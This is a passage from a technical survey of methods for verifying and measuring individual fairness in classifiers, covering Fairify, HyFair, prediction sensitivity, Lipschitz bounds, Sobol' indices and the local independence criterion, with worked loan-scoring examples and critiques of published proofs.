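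### Proving that no pair exists

Verification aims to prove that a model has no discriminatory pairs. John and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. Among all valid pairs of inputs that differ only in permitted ways, they look for the pair whose scores differ most. The model passes if that difference is at most ε; otherwise, the pair is a counterexample. Verification requires the model's complete formula, whereas a search for discriminatory pairs can use its outputs alone.

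A model can be certified under the score rule even if changing an applicant's sex would change the decision. Suppose a linear model's score is income in dollars divided by 100,000, plus 0.03 for men. Changing an applicant's sex always changes the score by 0.03, so the model passes at ε = 0.05. But with a cutoff of 0.5, it approves a man who earns $48,000, because he scores 0.51, and refuses a woman with the same income, because she scores 0.48.

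Curved models are much harder to verify. John and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even for polynomials of degree two, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. They make it more manageable by loosening some constraints, such as the requirement that ages be whole numbers. This adds imaginary applicants without removing any real ones, so a proof that covers them all also covers the real ones. But if the worst pair is aged 43.7, the verifier has to discard it and keep looking, and it may never finish.

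The proof has to cover the whole input space because individual fairness must hold for every applicant. Most earlier verification tools checked one input at a time, for example by proving that small changes to one photograph would not change its label. A proof of that kind for one loan applicant would not show that the model treats other applicants fairly.

Biswas and Rajan extended verification to neural networks with a tool called Fairify. It joins two copies of the network and has a solver look for a pair of inputs that differ only in protected attributes but lead to different decisions. Each neuron in these networks outputs zero when the weighted sum of its inputs is negative, so the solver must consider two cases per neuron. With 45 neurons, there are up to 2⁴⁵ combinations, or about 35 trillion.

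To reduce this number, Fairify divides the input space into blocks, such as people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week. Within a small block, many neurons always output zero, so removing them doesn't change the model's output there. The solver then has up to 100 seconds to find a discriminatory pair in the block or prove that it contains none. If it does neither, Fairify may remove more neurons that only seem inactive and try again.

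Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks trained on census, credit and bank marketing data. Without Fairify's simplifications, the solver could settle only one in 30 hours. Fairify settled 19 within 30 minutes each, and all 19 had discriminatory pairs. With an hour each and smaller blocks, it found pairs in three more and left three undecided. No network was fully certified. The closest was a German credit network, where Fairify proved 199 of 201 blocks free of pairs and found pairs in the other two. For 11 of the 12 census networks, it got through less than 1% of the 16,000 blocks in the first 30 minutes.

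A certificate proves that no discriminatory pair exists within the stated input ranges, but only for one exact set of weights. If the lender retrains the model, it needs a new proof. If Fairify had to remove neurons that only seemed inactive, the proof applies to the trimmed network rather than the original, so Biswas and Rajan suggest that developers could use the trimmed version instead.

### Counting how many outcomes one person could get

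A single pair anywhere is enough for a model to fail verification. Akash and colleagues (2025) try to measure how bad a failure is. They take one person's non-protected inputs and run the model with different combinations of protected values, such as every mix of age, race and sex. They then divide the range of scores from 0 to 1 into bins of width ε and count the bins that contain at least one score. If that count is k, the model is "k-discriminant". With ε = 0.05 there are 20 bins, so k can be at most 20.

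Using bins differs slightly from using a tolerance of 0.05. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 fall in different bins and give k = 2, the same as scores of 0.60 and 0.90. High values of k are more informative. For example, k = 19 is possible only if the scores span more than 0.85. But k can't exceed the number of combinations of protected attribute values, so comparisons between datasets need care. If sex is the only protected attribute and has two values, k is at most 2.

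Akash and colleagues' program, HyFair, alternates between proof and search. A solver first looks for the largest difference in output between two copies of the network that receive the same non-protected inputs. If the difference is at most 0.05, the network passes. Otherwise, HyFair takes the person the solver found, tries the other protected values and counts the bins. It then looks for someone with a higher k by simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. If the search stops improving, HyFair goes back to the solver for a new starting point.

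The solver was usually much faster than Fairify. On one census network, it found its first discriminatory pair in an average of 2.7 seconds, compared with 75.2 for Fairify, and it found more pairs than Fairify did on 17 of 20 networks. On the same census network, the four-hour annealing search found an average of 2,245 cases of discrimination, of which only about four reached the maximum of k = 19. The average maximum ranged from 16.5 to 20 across the twelve census networks, so for at least one set of qualifications, changing the protected attributes could move the score across most of its range.

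HyFair's certificates are less convincing. The paper excludes two bank marketing networks from the annealing search because HyFair had certified them as fair. But in the paper's own results, Fairify found discriminatory pairs in both networks, and the scores for one network fell into about five bins. Five occupied bins require a spread of more than 0.15, well above the tolerance of 0.05. If both programs covered the same inputs, that network's certificate cannot be right.

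Akash and colleagues also tried to repair the networks by retraining them on the cases HyFair found. This often reduced the number of violations but also often raised the maximum k. A developer who counted only violations could conclude that a network had improved even though its worst case had become worse.

### A threshold in bits

A tool from October 2026 shows how much the choice of measure matters. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026), in *FairLint-DL*, built an extension for code editors that takes a table of data, trains a small neural network on it and checks the network for discrimination in about 12 seconds once training is done. For each person, it averages the predicted probabilities over all combinations of protected values. If that average is p̄, it then calculates the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

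−p̄ log₂ p̄ − (1 − p̄) log₂(1 − p̄)

The tool flags a person as a case of discrimination if the result is above 0.1 bits. It flagged 96.0% of the people it tested in the census data, 51.6% in the bank data and all 200 in the German credit data.

These figures greatly overstate the evidence for discrimination because the measure, as Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari define it, mixes dependence on protected attributes with ordinary uncertainty about the outcome. If a model gives someone a probability of 0.70 whatever their age, race or sex, the protected attributes make no difference, but the formula still gives 0.88 bits, almost nine times the threshold of 0.1 bits. Anyone whose average probability is between about 1.3% and 98.7% will exceed that threshold.

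Another of the tool's measures, which separates them better, divides the lowest probability a person could get, over all protected values, by the highest. In the German credit data this ratio averaged 0.94, and it fell below the tool's limit of 0.80 for only 3.5% of people. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari present this as a case where individual and group measures disagree. But the tool calculates both numbers person by person, and a simpler explanation is that the network, whose accuracy was only 68.5%, was unsure about most applicants.

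The census result is more worrying, because the ratio averaged 0.58 and violated the limit for 69.8% of people. But the tool varied age, race, sex and country together, which gives 29,820 combinations per person. Some of these compare a teenager with someone in mid-career, whose incomes one would expect to differ. A ratio also exaggerates small changes between low probabilities, since 0.01 and 0.02 give a ratio of 0.50. And the tool trains its own network on the user's data, so its results may not hold for the model a lender uses.

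## Setting a threshold on the derivative: an income classifier and two text classifiers

A swap test compares two records, so somebody has to construct the second one. A derivative needs only the record in hand, because it measures how fast the output would start to change if the protected attribute moved slightly from its current value. Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning*, named this rate prediction sensitivity. For a model f and a protected attribute a, it is the absolute value of the derivative at one person's inputs x:

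|∂f(x)/∂a|

The goal was a measure of individual fairness that a company could compute for every prediction a neural network makes. A monitor would raise an alarm whenever the measure exceeded a threshold δ.

### How a computer finds the derivative

A neural network is a chain of simple steps, and the derivative of each step is easy to write down. Automatic differentiation software runs the network forwards, stores the intermediate values, then works backwards and multiplies the derivatives together. Developers already use it in training to calculate how the model's error changes with each weight. To get prediction sensitivity, they use it to calculate how the output changes with an input instead.

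Take the man who earns $70,000 and scores 0.70. A tiny network could produce that score as follows, with income in units of $100,000 and sex coded as 1 for men and 0 for women:

1. h = 2 × income + 0.2 × sex − 1, or zero if that is negative. For this man, h = 0.6.
2. z = 1.35 × h + 0.04 = 0.85.
3. score = 1/(1 + e^−z) = 0.70.

The score rises by 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 per unit of z, z rises by 1.35 per unit of h, and h rises by 0.2 per unit of sex. Multiplying these gives 0.057, the derivative of the score with respect to sex. Changing sex to 0 and running the network again gives a score of 0.64, so the true change is 0.06, close to the derivative. One backward pass gives the derivative for every input.

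The derivative can be a poor guide to the effect of changing someone's sex. The sex field is always 0 or 1, and the derivative describes only the slope at one of those ends. Suppose another model uses only sex, with z = 10 × sex − 5. Women score 0.007 and men 0.993, but the curve is almost flat at both ends, so the derivative is only 0.07. With a threshold of 0.1, the monitor would not flag this model, even though it decides entirely by sex. This is why Maughan and Near warn that prediction sensitivity is not an upper bound on the effect of changing the attribute.

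The last step of the network also distorts prediction sensitivity. Its slope is score × (1 − score), which is 0.25 for someone who scores 0.50 and about 0.05 for someone who scores 0.95. If sex adds the same amount to z for both people, the first still has about five times the prediction sensitivity of the second. An alarm based on prediction sensitivity will therefore pick out people who score near 0.50, as well as people for whom sex matters.

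### The income classifier

Maughan and Near tried the idea on Adult, the census income data from the previous section. They trained a network with two hidden layers, without trying to make it fair, and calculated two group statistics for gender. Statistical parity, the difference between the groups' rates of favourable predictions, was −0.04. Disparate impact, the ratio of those rates, was 0.53, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. A network that predicted a high income for about 8.5% of men and 4.5% of women would produce both figures.

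They then simulated the alarm by computing the prediction sensitivity to gender for each person in the test set and discarding the prediction if it exceeded the threshold. They recalculated both group statistics on the remaining predictions and repeated this for a range of thresholds. As the threshold fell, both statistics moved closer to equality.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Discarding a prediction doesn't make it fairer, and a lender would still have to decide about the people whose predictions were discarded. Maughan and Near had no independent record of which predictions were unfair, so they could not count false alarms or missed cases. The alarm also tends to remove undecided predictions, and removing those could by itself narrow the gap. A stronger test would discard the same number of undecided predictions without looking at gender, and check whether the gap narrows as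 much.

Maughan and Near computed the income classifier's sensitivity to each of 14 inputs. Education and occupation scored high, as expected, and gender and race also had a noticeable effect. But "relationship", which records whether someone is, for example, a husband or a wife, had the highest average sensitivity. Maughan and Near suspected that it acted as a proxy for gender. A monitor that checks only the gender field would miss any discrimination that occurs through the relationship field.

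### Why a threshold does not transfer between models

Maughan and Near expected the right threshold to depend on the training data, the network's design and the training method. A sensitivity of 0.1 may be low in a model whose other inputs have sensitivities around 10 but very high in another, so they conclude that sensitivities from different models cannot be compared. Even within one model, a small change to someone's other inputs can change the sensitivity by any amount, so a threshold that works for one applicant may miss blatant discrimination against a very similar one.

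The derivative also depends on the units of the protected attribute. If a developer codes sex as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 and adjusts the network to give everyone the same score as before, the loan applicant's derivative halves from 0.057 to 0.028. A threshold of 0.05 would flag the first version but not the second, even though each applicant gets the same score from both. A swap test would give 0.06 for both versions.

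Only a threshold of zero avoids this problem, because half of zero is still zero. Two recent papers use zero as the target. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) constructs insurance prices whose sensitivity to the protected attributes is zero. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) defines a version of statistical parity by derivatives along causal paths, and a developer can satisfy it by forcing a derivative on the path to zero. Both are methods for building a fair model, and neither gives an auditor a scale for judging a derivative of 0.03 in someone else's model.

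If there is no good threshold, Maughan and Near suggest watching the distribution of sensitivities instead. A few outliers would deserve investigation, and a gradual shift could mean that new applicants no longer resemble the training data.

### Counting the proxies

Two years later, *Prediction Sensitivity* (Maughan, Ngong and Near, 2022) changed the measure to deal with proxies like "relationship". The method trains an auxiliary model, A, to predict the protected attribute from the same inputs as the model under test, F. For each input, it multiplies the absolute derivatives of A and F, then adds up the products. An input contributes much only if it affects both A's prediction of the protected attribute and F's prediction. Suppose the derivatives for income and relationship are 0.1 and 0.8 in A, and 0.5 and 0.3 in F. The new sensitivity is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.29, 0.24 of which comes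 from relationship.

The lender needs to know people's protected status to train A, but not when a new applicant arrives. The test also requires access to the internals of both models, so journalists and other outsiders cannot run it. To set the tolerance, the developer stores the model's average sensitivity on a test set before release, and the monitor raises an alarm when a later prediction's sensitivity is far above that average. Maughan and colleagues advise against using such a prediction, and suggest passing the case to an expert or a default rule instead. This kind of threshold finds cases that are unusual for the model. It misses discrimination that affects everyone in a group to the same degree, because the average already includes it. The developer is supposed to check beforehand that the average is low, which again raises the problem of deciding what counts as low.

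Maughan and colleagues present the measure as an approximate test of counterfactual fairness. They accept that it will raise false alarms, because A learns correlations that may not be causal. Taking absolute values causes more false alarms. For example, Model B, the lender's model whose deduction for men exactly cancelled their higher income, is counterfactually fair, but the measure adds the two effects instead of letting them cancel.

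They also argue that it will produce no false negatives if A captures the correlations correctly and the derivatives are informative. The second condition is likely to fail in the cases that matter most, those of people whose inputs reveal their sex most clearly. If A ends in the same S-shaped curve as the loan network, its slope is 0.25 when it predicts a 50% chance that someone is a woman, but only 0.01 when it predicts a 99% chance. These people can therefore get the smallest weights and the lowest sensitivity.

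Real data don't come with a list of unfair predictions, so Maughan and colleagues made one to test the measure. They trained a second classifier on data in which every person appeared twice, once with each value of the protected attribute and both times with the same outcome. They treated a prediction as unfair if the two classifiers disagreed about it, and checked whether sensitivity was higher for those people. The table gives the ROC-AUC for using sensitivity to rank "unfair" predictions above "fair" ones, for classifiers trained for 40 passes over the data. COMPAS is a dataset about criminal defendants, used to predict who will reoffend.

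| Dataset | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 69.8% | 66.7% |
| COMPAS | 76.4% | 74.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the measure carries some information, but a monitor this weak would misjudge many people. Part of the signal may also be unrelated to discrimination, because two separately trained networks disagree most often about borderline people, whose derivatives the S-shaped curve inflates. Maughan and colleagues note that the second classifier may be unfair as well, because copying a person and changing only the attribute leaves the proxies in place. Ngong, Maughan and Near (2022) write in *Prediction Sensitivity*, a later summary of the work, that they had to make major assumptions about the world to run these experiments, and that it may be impossible to tell whether those assumptions are reasonable.

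### From the derivative to the Lipschitz condition

Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, extended the measure to models that choose among several classes, and connected it to individual fairness with a proof. Their accumulated prediction sensitivity is

P = wᵀJv

J is a table with a row for each class k and a column for each input i. Each entry is |∂fₖ/∂xᵢ|, the absolute rate at which the probability of class k changes with input i. The lists w and v weight the classes and the inputs, respectively. The weights in each list are never negative and sum to 1, so P is a weighted average of the entries in J.

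For the loan applicant, the classes are "approve" and "refuse", and the inputs are income and sex. His approval probability changes by 0.57 per $100,000 of income and by 0.057 per unit of sex, and the refusal probability changes by the same amounts in the opposite direction. For the same model, P is 0.057 if all the input weight is on sex and 0.31 if the weight is split equally between income and sex.

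Krishna and colleagues prove that P can never exceed L if the model satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L. They assume that D and d, the distances between outputs and between people, are both p-norms. This family of distances includes the ordinary straight-line distance and the sum of absolute differences. The proof takes five steps:

1. Take a person x, and create x′ by adding a small amount h to input i and leaving everything else alone. The distance between x and x′ is then |h|.
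2. By the Lipschitz condition, D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · |h|.
3. A p-norm is never smaller than the largest of the differences it combines. So for every class k, |fₖ(x′) − fₖ(x)| ≤ L · |h|.
4. Divide both sides by |h| and let h shrink towards zero. The left side becomes the derivative, so |∂fₖ/∂xᵢ| ≤ L.
5. This holds for every class and every input, so no entry in J exceeds L. A weighted average of numbers that are at most L is also at most L, so P ≤ L.

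An auditor can use the contrapositive of this result to prove unfairness. If P is above L, the model must violate the Lipschitz condition under those distances. For the loan applicant, P = 0.057 proves a violation if L is 0.05, but not if L is 0.10.

However, the violation may not involve two real people. Step 1 compares the applicant with someone whose sex is 0.99, and an output can slope steeply at 1 yet have the same value at 0 and 1. A regulator who cares only about pairs of possible applicants would also need to swap the applicant's sex from 1 to 0 and compare the outputs.

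A low P does not prove that a model meets the condition. The model that scored women 0.007 and men 0.993 has P = 0.07 with all the input weight on sex, which is below an L of 0.10. But the two scores differ by 0.99 and the distance between the people is 1, so the difference is almost ten times what the condition allows. Averaging can also hide a violation. If a model has 100 equally weighted inputs, and the derivative is 2 for one of them and zero for the rest, P is only 0.02.

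*Continual Audit of Individual Fairness in Deployed Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, a 2022 conference poster by Maughan, Ngong and Near, announces a proof that prediction sensitivity is an upper bound on individual fairness. That is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper's caution, which is correct for a derivative at a single point. Krishna and colleagues' bound goes in the opposite direction, using the fairness of the whole model to limit the size of its derivatives.

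### A theorem about swaps, not statistical parity

Krishna and colleagues also state that P is zero if a model satisfies statistical parity and v puts weight only on protected inputs. But their proof defines parity as f giving the same output whenever the protected inputs change and all others stay fixed. This differs from the usual meaning of statistical parity, which is that groups receive favourable predictions at equal rates.

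The two lenders' models show that neither condition implies the other. Model A scores people on income alone, so its derivative with respect to sex is zero, but men still score higher on average if they earn more. Model B deducts 0.10 from men's scores. If men's incomes have the same distribution as women's but shifted up by $10,000, the deduction gives both groups the same distribution of scores. Model B then satisfies statistical parity, but its P for sex is 0.10.

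An appendix to the paper comes close to acknowledging the problem. It describes a simulated employer whose model scores applicants on years of education and hair length. Women in the simulation have longer hair. The model never receives gender, so its direct derivative with respect to gender is zero. Krishna and colleagues therefore recommend estimating how much hair length changes with gender and multiplying that by the model's derivative with respect to hair length. The estimated change is 7.98 units, so for an applicant with a score of 0.5, this gives 0.25 × 7.98, or about 2. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the result shows that gender affects the score but doesn't measure by how much. The local independence criterion builds on the same idea of counting an attribute's effect on the other inputs.

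### The two text classifiers

A biography has no field for sex, so applying P to text means deciding which words carry the protected attribute. Krishna and colleagues tested several choices of words on two classifiers. One predicts which of 28 occupations a person has from a short biography in the Bias in Bios dataset. The other predicts whether a comment from a Wikipedia discussion page, in the Jigsaw Toxicity dataset, is toxic. Both represent each word by a list of numbers called an embedding, and the derivatives measure how the output changes as those numbers change.

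The simplest choice of v puts equal weight on every word. A second puts weight only on words from a published list of gendered terms, such as "she". A third uses an auxiliary model that predicts gender from the text, and gives more weight to words that affect its prediction. The third choice can give weight to words with no explicit gender, such as "volleyball", if they appear more often in texts about women. In two further versions, Krishna and colleagues multiplied the weights by the embeddings. For comparison, they ran a swap test that replaced words like "she" with "he" and added up the changes in probability over all classes.

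They then hired crowd workers to judge whether 900 predictions from each classifier looked biased. At least three workers saw each text with the model's prediction, and the majority decided. In one example the workers were given, the model labels Mary, who has 25 years of experience in data analytics, as a nurse. The table shows each measure's correlation with these judgments, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

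| Measure | Bias in Bios | Jigsaw Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| P, equal weight on all words | 0.206 | 0.117 |
| Swap test | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| P, list of gendered words | 0.340 | 0.227 |
| P, gendered words and embeddings | 0.363 | 0.295 |
| P, auxiliary model | 0.397 | 0.358 |
| P, auxiliary model and embeddings | 0.441 | 0.374 |

The best version of P beat the swap test on both datasets, but its correlation of 0.441 accounts for only about 19% of the variation in the judgments. The judges also agreed only moderately with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.43 for the biographies and 0.47 for the comments.

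The judges saw a text and a label but could not know what the model would have predicted for a man, so they judged whether the mistake fitted a stereotype. An auxiliary model that has learned which words go with women in the same data has also learned something about stereotypes, so it is not surprising that P correlates with their judgments. This correlation does not show that P detects discrimination better than a swap. The swap test measures whether the prediction depends on the words it changes, so a low correlation with people's guesses does not count against it.

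Krishna and colleagues also sampled only predictions that the classifiers had got wrong, because they expected to find more bias among them, and the judges labelled about half as biased. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about correct predictions, which make up most of a good classifier's output.

The auxiliary model needs to be good. When Krishna and colleagues removed half of the texts about women from its training data, the correlation on the biographies fell to 0.259, below that of the swap test. Training the auxiliary model on the other dataset also reduced the correlation, to 0.365 for the biographies and 0.238 for the comments. They recommend using the list of gendered words if no strong auxiliary model is available.

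Krishna and colleagues set no threshold, because they find the absolute value of P hard to interpret. They would use P only to compare two models with the same inputs and classes. Maughan and Near ruled out even that comparison. For tables of applicants, Krishna and colleagues have the better case, since a change in probability per unit of the same input means the same thing in both models. The comparison is harder to defend for text if each model learns its own embeddings, because doubling all the embeddings and halving the weights that act on them halves the derivatives without changing any prediction.

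### The share of variance that an attribute explains

A derivative describes one person's prediction. Global sensitivity analysis, which engineers use to find out which inputs matter in a complex simulation, describes a whole population instead. Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, applied it to protected attributes. The basic measure is the first-order Sobol' index. For an attribute S, it is

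Var(E[f | S]) / Var(f)

To calculate the index for sex, an auditor finds the average output for men and for women, takes the variance of those averages across the population, and divides it by the variance of all outputs. The result is the share of the variation that sex explains by itself, from 0 to 1. It has no units, so it doesn't depend on whether sex is coded as 0 and 1 or as −1 and 1. Calculating it also requires no access to the model's internals. Bénesse and colleagues associate an index of zero with statistical parity, and the two are equivalent for yes/no decisions.

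The first-order index misses effects that depend on another input. If two independent inputs each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability and the output is their product, the average output is zero whatever the first input's value, so that input's first-order index is 0. Yet changing the first input always reverses the output's sign. The total index includes such joint effects and equals 1 here. When inputs are correlated, Bénesse and colleagues calculate each index both with and without the influence an attribute shares with other inputs.

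Bénesse and colleagues also applied the same pair of versions of a related index, based on the whole distribution of outputs, to real data. For a classifier trained on Adult, much of the influence of sex came through other inputs, which supports Maughan and Near's suspicion about proxies. For the COMPAS risk scores of 7,214 defendants, gender and race had almost no influence on the score, but race influenced the errors when the scores were compared with who had reoffended within two years. Tests of how much an output depends on race would not reveal this, because they do not measure whether the output was right.

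A share of variance is an average, so it can be small even when the effect on a few people is large. For example, 10,000 loan applicants, half of them women, might have scores that average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20 before sex has any effect. One model then gives every man a score 0.06 higher than a woman with the same record. Another model's scores don't depend on sex for 9,900 of the applicants, but the remaining 100 get 0.80 if they are men and 0.20 if they are women.

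| | 0.06 for everyone | 0.60 for 1% of people |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 2.2% | 0.02% |
| Total index | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Largest change from a swap | 0.06 | 0.60 |

The total index does not distinguish the models, because variance depends on the square of the effect, and an effect ten times as large on a hundredth of the people contributes the same amount. The first-order index makes the second model look a hundred times better. An auditor who accepted anything below 3% would pass both models, leaving 100 people with scores that depend mostly on their sex. The auditor could find these people by computing derivatives or swaps person by person, but only if they are among the people tested.

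### Who chooses the distance?

Krishna and colleagues' bound is the only one of these measures by which a large derivative proves that a model violates individual fairness. The proof is relative to the distance the auditor chooses, and Eva (2024) argues in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* that there is no principled way to choose one.

Two people could be called similar if they match on the traits that best predict the outcome, such as repayment. But a second algorithm would have to find those traits, and somebody would have to check that it is fair. Using the Lipschitz condition for that check would require another distance, which would raise the same problem again, without end. Equally accurate algorithms may also pick different traits and so produce different distances. Eva considers asking people to judge similarity instead, but cites two objections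 from the philosopher Will Fleisher. The judges may be biased, and deciding whether race may count as a relevant difference is already a moral judgment about fairness, which the condition was supposed to help with.

Eva would compare groups instead. Under base rate tracking, the gap between two groups' average risk scores should equal the gap between their actual rates. If 10% of men and 8% of women default, men's average score should be two percentage points higher. This requires no measure of distance between individuals, but it also can't protect individuals. A lender could swap the scores of a reliable woman and an unreliable one without changing the women's average. Eva accepts this but replies that other group statistics, such as error rates, would reveal the practice if it affected many people. Those statistics would do little for a single reliable woman, though individual fairness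 was meant to protect people like her.

Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, shows how weak the condition can be. If the distance between any two people is 1, not just between any man and any woman, every model with outputs between 0 and 1 passes. Even with a sensible distance, someone can manipulate a fair model without breaking the condition. For example, they could reverse the order of all scores between 0.50 and 0.60, so that 0.50 stays the same and 0.60 becomes 0.40, and lower every score above 0.60 by 0.20. No two scores end up further apart than before, so the new model still passes. But a person who had 0.60 now ranks below one who had 0.50, and a group with many members in that range loses the most. Prediction sensitivity would not reveal the change either, because reversing a slope leaves its absolute value the same.

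Defenders of the condition can reply that it is meant to make people choose the distance openly, as Dwork and colleagues intended. Räz sees some merit in this but doubts that openness has to take the form of a distance. The reply works for a distance that someone has proposed and defended in public, but not for the p-norm in Krishna and colleagues' proof when an auditor applies it to a table of applicants. In that case, a man and a woman with the same record are at distance 1 only because a programmer coded sex as 0 and 1. If the programmer had used −1 and 1, the distance would be 2, and the same L would allow twice the difference in their scores.

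## The local independence criterion and what a violation proves

An auditor can avoid choosing a distance between applicants by describing how their records came about. Two people then count as alike if their records differ only in what the protected attribute caused. *fAux* (Castiglione, Wu and colleagues, 2022) bases a derivative test on this idea and offers a proof that any model that does not pass the test is unfair to individuals. The proof works for an attribute such as age, which can change in small steps, but it can fail for sex or race as most datasets record them.

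### People who share everything except the attribute

The theory starts with a formula for a person's record x:

x = f_g(z⊥, ψ(c))

Here c is the protected attribute, z⊥ is everything about the person unrelated to c, and ψ(c) is everything that c influences. The function f_g combines them into the model's inputs. In the loan example, z⊥ is U, the combined effect of training, hours and luck on a person's income. If c is 1 for men and 0 for women, and being male adds $10,000, then income in units of $100,000 is U + 0.1c. The man who earns $70,000 has U = 0.6.

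Castiglione and colleagues call a model f individually fair if it gives exactly the same output to any two records with the same z⊥:

f(f_g(z⊥, ψ(c))) = f(f_g(z⊥, ψ(c′)))

The man on $70,000 must therefore get the same score as a woman on $60,000, since both have U = 0.6. Model A fails because it scores people on income alone, and Model B passes because it deducts 0.10 from men's scores. The results are the same under counterfactual fairness.

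This definition differs from unawareness and the Lipschitz condition more than Castiglione and colleagues suggest when they present it as common ground between those two and counterfactual fairness. Model A satisfies unawareness but fails this definition. The Lipschitz condition lets outputs differ slightly when people differ slightly, whereas this definition treats everyone with the same z⊥ as being at distance 0.

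The definition also depends on what "unrelated" means. Castiglione and colleagues require only that z⊥ be uncorrelated with c, which is not enough. Suppose U is 0.6 for every woman, while half of men have 0.4 and half have 0.8. The averages are equal, so the correlation is zero, yet everyone's sex can be inferred from U. A lender who approves only people with U between 0.5 and 0.7 would approve every woman and no man, and would still meet the definition. This can't happen if z⊥ is independent of c. A fair model's output then depends only on something that has the same distribution in every group, so approval rates must be equal.

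### The criterion and its theorem

The local independence criterion, or LIC, limits the derivative of the output with respect to the protected attribute:

|∂f(x)/∂c| ≤ δ

If there are several protected attributes, the criterion uses the largest derivative. Prediction sensitivity holds every other input fixed, but this criterion also accounts for changes in the inputs that the protected attribute c influences. By the chain rule, the derivative is a sum over the inputs. Each term is the rate at which the output changes with that input, times the rate at which that input changes with c. For Model B, the direct effect of sex and its effect through income cancel out.

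| | Prediction sensitivity to sex | Derivative used in the LIC |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0 |

The LIC can't support an objection to Model B's direct use of sex. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* handles this case by testing each causal path separately. On every path the developer has ruled out, the product of the derivatives must be zero for all values of the attribute and the background variables. Model B fails on the direct path from sex to score. Castiglione and colleagues leave discrimination along particular paths outside the scope of their test.

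They prove that a model that violates the LIC also violates their definition of individual fairness. The theorem concerns the true derivative, which they estimate in practice with an auxiliary model.

### The proof, line by line

For any one person z⊥ stays fixed, so we can write the output as f(c). The proof then has five steps:

1. Suppose the model violates the LIC for this person. At least one protected attribute then has a derivative larger than δ, so it is enough to consider that one: |f′(c)| > δ.
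2. The derivative is the limit of [f(c + Δc) − f(c)] / Δc as the step Δc shrinks to zero. Both outputs belong to records with the same z⊥.
3. Stop at a step that is small but not zero. The ratio then misses the derivative by some error ξ, so f′(c) = [f(c + Δc) − f(c)] / Δc + ξ.
4. Substitute this into step 1 and multiply by |Δc|. This gives |f(c + Δc) − f(c)| > (δ − ξ)|Δc|.
5. If δ is much larger than ξ, the right side is above zero. Two records with the same z⊥ therefore get different outputs, which the definition forbids.

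Step 4 has a mistake, because ξ can be negative. For example, if the derivative is −0.30 and the ratio is −0.25, then ξ is −0.05. With δ = 0.29, step 4 would give 0.25 > 0.34, which is false. Replacing ξ with the size of the error, |ξ|, gives 0.25 > 0.24 and corrects the proof.

Step 5 only needs |ξ| to be smaller than δ, but Castiglione and colleagues write as if the tester should choose δ to be much larger than ξ. The tester sets δ in advance, and ξ shrinks to zero with the step, so for any δ above zero, a short enough step meets the condition. The argument works even for δ = 0, because a short enough step makes the error smaller than the derivative. The theorem amounts to the fact that a function with a nonzero slope is not constant.

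### What the tolerance is for

If any nonzero derivative proves unfairness, the LIC needs a reason to have a tolerance. Castiglione and colleagues' reason is that the model and the data "introduce inevitable noise". Noise in the auditor's estimate of the derivative is a good reason for a tolerance, because if the estimate is always within δ of the truth, an estimate above δ proves that the true derivative is not zero.

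A network trained on a finite sample will usually give some tiny accidental weight to the protected attribute or its proxies, which violates a definition of fairness that requires identical outputs. By that definition, a model with a derivative of 0.1 is just as unfair as one with a derivative of 0.3, even though only the first passes the LIC at δ = 0.2. Nearly every trained network is probably unfair in this sense, so proving that a particular one is unfair reveals little about it.

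A tolerance could also mark how much discrimination is acceptable. Castiglione and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they expect regulatory standards or manual audit results to set δ, and RBC Borealis, as the institute is now called, repeats the point in its explanation of the method. But a regulator who sets δ at 0.2 accepts some dependence on sex, which the definition rules out. Castiglione and colleagues also relax the definition when they label simulated cases for their experiments. They count a prediction as discriminatory only if swapping the attribute changes it by more than a limit, which they derive from how much such differences vary in data without bias.

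Akash and colleagues avoid the mismatch by putting the tolerance ε into the definition itself. With a definition like theirs, though, the theorem no longer holds. Suppose the output is

f(c) = 0.5 + 0.001 sin(1000c)

The model's output has a slope of 1 at c = 0, which is five times a δ of 0.2. But the output stays between 0.499 and 0.501, so the outputs for any two people with the same z⊥ differ by at most 0.002. A model can therefore violate the LIC by a wide margin and still be fair at ε = 0.05. This is consistent with step 4 of the proof, because the difference guaranteed there shrinks with Δc.

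### An attribute with only two values

The proof also assumes that c + Δc is a value somebody could have. If a dataset codes sex as 0 or 1, the only possible step is 1. Suppose the output is

f(c) = 0.5 + 0.4c(1 − c)

The slope is 0.4 at c = 0. The table shows what the corrected proof guarantees for steps of different sizes when δ is 0.2.

| Step Δc | Ratio in step 3 | Error ξ | Guaranteed difference | Actual difference |
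|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.016 | 0.036 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | none | 0 |

This curve gives men and women the same output, 0.5, but its slope is 0.4 for women and −0.4 for men, so the LIC flags everyone. The output rises to 0.6 at c = 0.5, but nobody has that value. The model is fair by Castiglione and colleagues' definition, so it is a counterexample to the theorem. A neural network could easily learn such a curve, because training data in which c is always 0 or 1 do not determine the output between those values.

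For a two-valued attribute, the derivative also depends on an arbitrary choice. Income could follow the rule U + 0.1c or the rule U + 0.1c². Both add $10,000 for men and nothing for women, so no data could distinguish them. But they give Model A different derivatives:

| | Income = U + 0.1c | Income = U + 0.1c² |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative for a woman | 0.10 | 0 |
| Derivative for a man | 0.10 | 0.20 |
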